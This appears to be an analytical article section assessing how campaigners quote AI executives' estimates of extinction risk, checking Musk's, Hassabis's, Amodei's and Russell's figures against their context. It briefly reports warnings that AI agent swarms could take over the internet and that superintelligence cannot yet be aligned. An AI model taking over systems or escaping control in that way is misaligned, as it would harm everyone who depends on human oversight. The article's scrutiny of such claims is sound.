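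Altman's criticism has also circulated as an attack on people who cite a 25% chance of AI destroying the world. Neither Free Press Journal nor SiliconANGLE includes that figure, so the line needs checking against Senra's recording before anyone quotes it. If Altman did say it about Amodei, he misstated Amodei's estimate, as an overconfident caption would, because things going "really, really badly" need not mean the end of the world. His reported argument is about how companies talk about risk and who gains power from the fear, and it gives no reason to think that 25% is too high. Altman also helped create the messaging he was criticising, since his "lights out for all of us" is among the best-known warnings in the field.

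### Musk and annihilation

Musk's clips come closest to literal claims about extinction because two of the three mention annihilation alongside a percentage. The wording of all three comes from ControlAI's page, so it is worth checking against the recordings before reuse.

The earliest quote, from Musk in March 2018, doesn't contain a percentage: "Mark my words — AI is far more dangerous than nukes." The Species list gives a timestamp for it, so viewers can find the question and the surrounding sentences. On its own, the line is a comparison with nuclear weapons, and "dangerous" could refer to how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or both. It doesn't necessarily refer to extinction, since a nuclear war might leave survivors, and so might something worse. "Catastrophe" is therefore a safer caption than "extinction." Including the year would show that Musk said this long before he was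 running xAI.

In February 2025 Musk was much more specific. He thought a good outcome was "like 80% likely", with "only 20% chance of annihilation". The two figures again add up to 100%, but Musk's 20% refers only to annihilation, whereas Amodei's figure for a bad outcome covers a range of disasters. Taken literally, Musk was giving a 20% chance that humanity is destroyed, so "extinction" is a fair caption. He may have been speaking loosely, since it would be odd if AI had to either turn out well or annihilate everyone.

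Cutting the 80% from Musk's statement changes his apparent attitude. He was saying that he expected AI to go well, and "only" was part of that reassurance. Without the first half, "only 20% chance of annihilation" sounds flippant or sarcastic. The size of the risk stays the same, and a campaigner could fairly say that a one-in-five chance of annihilation is outrageous whatever the other possible outcomes are. ControlAI keeps both halves, although an ellipsis between them marks missing words and the entry includes no question.

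Musk's answer to Senator Cruz in March 2025 is even harder to interpret without the question. When Cruz asked about killer robots annihilating humanity, Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", and he put the timeframe at 5 to 10 years. Musk had used the word "annihilation" himself a month earlier, so a caption reading "Musk gives a 10 to 20% chance of AI annihilating humanity" would be close to what he accepted, but it would be misleading to say he predicted killer robots, since Cruz introduced that idea.

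A clip that ends at "20% likely" omits the lower figure, which Musk gave last, perhaps as a correction. This statement is the most alarming of his because it puts the danger between 2030 and 2035. Neither the February remark nor any of Amodei's quoted estimates includes a date by which the disaster would happen.

After releasing xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said that "most likely it'll be good", according to Axios, which is compatible with his 80%. He added that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. In February 2026, according to ControlAI's page, he called it "foolish to assume" that humans could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Humans could lose control without being annihilated, and Musk may believe that machines will take charge and still treat people well. A supercut that played this line straight after "20% chance of annihilation"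 would encourage viewers to hear two separate predictions as one.

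## Demis Hassabis and claims about AI leaders as a group

Unlike Amodei and Musk, Hassabis declines to put a percentage on the risk, and campaigners have much less to quote from him. ControlAI's quotations page, *AI Industry Leaders*, has three entries under his name, including a sentence he signed but did not write. He still matters to the compilations because any claim about what "the CEOs" believe includes him.

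### The two spoken remarks

In February 2025, according to ControlAI, Hassabis said that claiming there was nothing to worry about "seems insane" when the technology was so powerful, "obviously dual purpose" (usable for good or harm) and not fully understood. He rejected complacency but did not say how bad the harm might be, so a caption about extinction would go beyond his words. ControlAI added the quotation's opening words, "some say", in brackets. Hassabis may have gone on to criticise people at the other extreme, who think disaster is certain, but only the recording would show whether he did.

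He was in Paris that month for the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. The remark isn't in his Axios (2025) interview from the summit or in the transcript of his joint appearance there with Amodei in Gee's *Letters #314/315* (2026), so it probably comes from another conversation. He told Axios that competition made AI harder to keep safe and that countries seemed to be cooperating less. On stage with Amodei, he named two big risks: bad actors using the technology to do harm, and the systems getting out of control or having the wrong goals. The interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried about such scenarios all the time, and "that's why I don't sleep very much". This would make a more striking clip than "seems insane", though he doesn't mention extinction in it either.

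The other spoken entry is from October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) gives the same wording as ControlAI. Hassabis said the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change", and must not be as slow to respond. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* adds that he wanted international bodies modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He was comparing how quickly governments should respond, and climate change could do enormous damage without killing everyone.

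A radio interview from the same period would be a better starting point for an editor who wanted Hassabis talking about extinction itself. According to the programme description for BBC Radio 4's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, he discussed AI's downsides with the presenter Evan Davis, "including the potential extinction of the human race". The description doesn't quote him, and Davis may have raised the subject.

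### What signing the 2023 statement means

The third entry is the 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* presents the sentence as a way for people to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and see how many others share that concern. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed. Musk is not among the prominent signatories on the page, although two co-founders of xAI are. ControlAI prints the sentence under Hassabis's and Altman's names but not under Amodei's, which leaves out the only time Amodei clearly put his name to the word "extinction".

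A person who signs the statement accepts that AI could cause extinction and that the risk is large enough to deserve attention from governments. Someone who thought the chance was one in a billion could hardly sign in good faith. But signers don't have to agree on a number. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign, because a risk can deserve priority for its severity as well as its likelihood.

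The statement also does not specify a policy. "Mitigating" could mean a ban, a licensing system or more safety research, which the companies say they already do. If a supercut shows Hassabis's signature and then calls for a ban on superintelligence, the caption should distinguish his concern from ControlAI's policy. It should also say that he signed the sentence, since quotation marks beside his portrait suggest that he spoke it.

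Signing the statement reveals little about how likely a signatory thinks extinction is. Lila Ibrahim, another DeepMind signatory, was the company's chief operating officer when she signed and is now its chief AI readiness officer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that when asked how likely she thought extinction was, she answered, "It's not zero".

### Hassabis's answer on p(doom)

Hassabis had given much the same answer a year earlier, in July 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom), which Fridman defined as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. Hassabis said he had no number because one would imply "a level of precision that is not there", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He did say the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering.

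In the rest of the answer, he explained why he continues to build AI. He didn't know how fast the technology would develop or how controllable it would be, and he thought the stakes were huge in both directions, so he considered "cautious optimism" the sensible approach. He said he would be "really worried for humanity" if nothing like AI were coming, given climate change, disease and scarce resources. He also wanted perhaps ten times as much effort on defining and addressing the risks.

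A clip of "definitely non-zero" would be accurate but weak, since almost anything possible has a non-zero chance. "Probably non-negligible" is a stronger claim, and a fair clip would include it. Fridman's definition also covers people destroying civilisation in other ways, so neither phrase is strictly an estimate of extinction by AI. Windows Central also quotes Hassabis as saying he didn't think "today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk". He could still worry about later systems, but a supercut that used only his warnings would hide the distinction between current and later systems.

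The closest thing to a DeepMind estimate on ControlAI's page comes from Shane Legg, who co-founded the company with Hassabis. When asked in 2011 about the probability of human extinction from AI, Legg said of the period within a year of something like human-level AI, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The width of that range lends some support to Hassabis's reason for not giving a number.

### Stuart Russell's figures for the group

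In a clip that ControlAI posted on 29 October 2025, the computer scientist Russell nevertheless says that the CEOs building the technology put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 30% if they succeed. The public record at that time was quite different.

| Leader | Public estimate by October 2025 | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | No number | — |
| Amodei | 10–25%, later 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation; things going "really, really badly" |
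| Hassabis | "Non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | Civilisation destroying itself |
| Musk | 20%, later "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Annihilation |

Only Musk had given a number in Russell's range for the outcome Russell named. Amodei's figures fall inside the range, but they cover more than that outcome. In a fuller version of his 2023 answer, included in the journalist Garrison Lovely's collection of executives' statements, he combined several dangers: failures of the model itself, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI might provoke, and a society unable to cope. None of the four had said 30% in the remarks that the campaigns quote. The 30% figure may come from the Future of Life Institute post on the Species list, which attributed to Musk an estimate of a 20 to 30% chance of "existential catastrophe".

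Russell's "if" makes some difference. His figure is the risk once the companies have built what they are trying to build, which is higher than the overall risk when success is uncertain:

overall extinction risk = chance of success × extinction risk after success

This assumes that all the danger comes from success. Someone who thought success was 80% likely and put the overall risk at 20% would put the risk after success at 25%. The adjustment could raise a leader's estimate within Russell's range, but it can't be applied to Altman or Hassabis, who hadn't given an estimate.

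Russell gave a lower figure in August 2024, when ControlAI quotes him as saying that the companies thought there was "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction. Amodei's public range already began at 10% by then, but it included misuse, so a lower figure for loss of control alone could be consistent with it. The leaders' public statements don't show their estimates doubling or tripling over the next fourteen months, as Russell's two figures would suggest, since Amodei's 2025 figure was the top of his 2023 range.

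Russell may have been drawing on private conversations. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, made a similar claim more carefully in May 2023, saying he had not met anyone in the AI labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. Tallinn made it clear that he was reporting what people had told him. Russell's "the CEOs say" sounds like a summary of public statements, and it is wrong as a summary of them. A caption could accurately say that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and that Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20%.

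### The leaders who disagree

Such a caption would still cover only some of the people who run large AI companies. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". He compared it to people in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. In April 2024 he was more guarded and said only that nothing the field was working on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

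Yann LeCun, then a leading researcher at Facebook, was a guest at the dinner Zuckerberg held in 2014 to talk Musk out of his fears. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely quotes, they told Musk that a few misguided voices had warped his views. LeCun later became one of the most prominent people arguing that AI companies spread fear to influence regulation.

ControlAI's lists of industry leaders and researchers don't include Zuckerberg, Huang or LeCun. They do include Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, quoting his December 2023 remark that even specialised AI "could be very bad for humanity" because of the weapons it might make possible. That same month, Bezos said on Fridman's podcast that AI tools were "much more likely to help us and save us" than to destroy us. The two remarks probably come from the same interview. If so, ControlAI has quoted him out of context, because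 readers would think he shares its alarm when his overall view was optimistic. In 2018 he had dismissed the idea of an AI overlord that "kills us all" as "overhyped".

A compilation about leaders who acknowledge the danger doesn't have to include those who deny it. It becomes misleading when the narration implies that all AI leaders agree, as PauseAI's flyer does, although it mentions LeCun. Leaders can also use the same term to mean different things. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called AI an existential risk in 2023 but defined that as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which falls short of extinction.

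### Sales talk and distraction

Huang and Zuckerberg have a commercial reason to be reassuring. Some critics think the warnings have a commercial motive too. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a trillion-dollar company needs to be selling an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* calls the warnings as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction.

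Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks that the risks can be real and that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". He doesn't claim that the executives are lying, so his argument can't show that a clip misrepresents its speaker. If he is right, though, the campaigns may be giving the companies free advertising when they repeat the warnings.

Other critics accuse the executives of bad faith. They say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does and from its embarrassing failures, or that it invites regulation that only the largest companies could afford to follow. In late 2024, Lovely answered them in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* by looking at who gives the warnings. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. If fear of extinction served the industry, those firms'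 leaders should have been spreading it, but Musk was the only sitting head of a Big Tech firm to explicitly call AI an existential risk.

Lovely also found that the warnings had softened as the companies grew. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer he did not expect humanity to die out. A year later Amodei said "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. Lovely thinks pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators explains the softer warnings, though he acknowledges that the executives may have changed their minds.

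This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy but weaker evidence about any one company. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and has little to gain from fear, whereas a start-up raising billions might want investors to think its product could transform the world. Lovely answered in 2024 that AI companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract money. But by October 2026, as Serazio pointed out, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings.

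The oldest statements are harder to explain as marketing, because Altman and Musk had no AI products to sell when they made them. Altman called machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. A biographer of Hassabis said in an interview with Yascha Mounk that Musk was voicing terror of AI as early as 2012, when he first met Hassabis. These early warnings are good evidence of what the two men believed at the time, though not of their current views.

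### Insiders' accounts

Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 contradicted the marketing theory. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. If he is right, the leaders are more worried than the clips suggest. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could have heard such conversations. But he named no one and outsiders can't check his account, so it can't justify a stronger caption for any particular executive.

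Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is broader than Hubinger's claim.

Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A blunder seems more likely. Serazio's point about power still applies, but a company preparing to sell shares gains little when one of its senior scientists says the company doesn't know how to control what it is building. The post is strong evidence that Hubinger is sincere and that people at Anthropic can say such things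 openly, but it doesn't show that Amodei shares his estimate of the extinction risk.

### The calls for a slowdown

Amodei and Altman went further themselves that weekend. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC7 Los Angeles, Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. He warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Altman wrote that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He said "pacing" did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

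Hassabis had said something similar in January, on stage with Amodei at Davos. He said a "slightly slower pace" might be good if companies and countries could coordinate. When the moderator suggested that everyone should hope AI took longer to arrive, he said he would prefer that. "But you guys could do something about that," she replied. Amodei had already said he was not slowing down alone because rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace.

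A public call for everyone to slow down is better evidence of sincerity than a remark about p(doom), because it is awkward to tell investors and invites people to hold the speaker to it. But the speaker gives up fairly little if slowing down depends on competitors doing the same. Slowing down alone would be a much greater sacrifice and much stronger evidence. When Hassabis joined Google, he secured a pledge that it would never use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Ten years later, Google had dropped the pledge and was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces. The episode suggests that his concern was real, but that a leader's concern may not bind his company.

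A call to slow down is also not the same as support for the campaigns' demands for a ban or a pause, since Altman explicitly ruled out stopping. *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), published by Fight for the Future, nevertheless described the company heads as calling for a "pause". The digital rights group, which campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, distrusts the executives but still thinks their technology is dangerous. Taking the warnings seriously has not distracted its director, Evan Greer, from present harms. Greer wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to hold the companies accountable for harm they have already done as well as preventing future harm.
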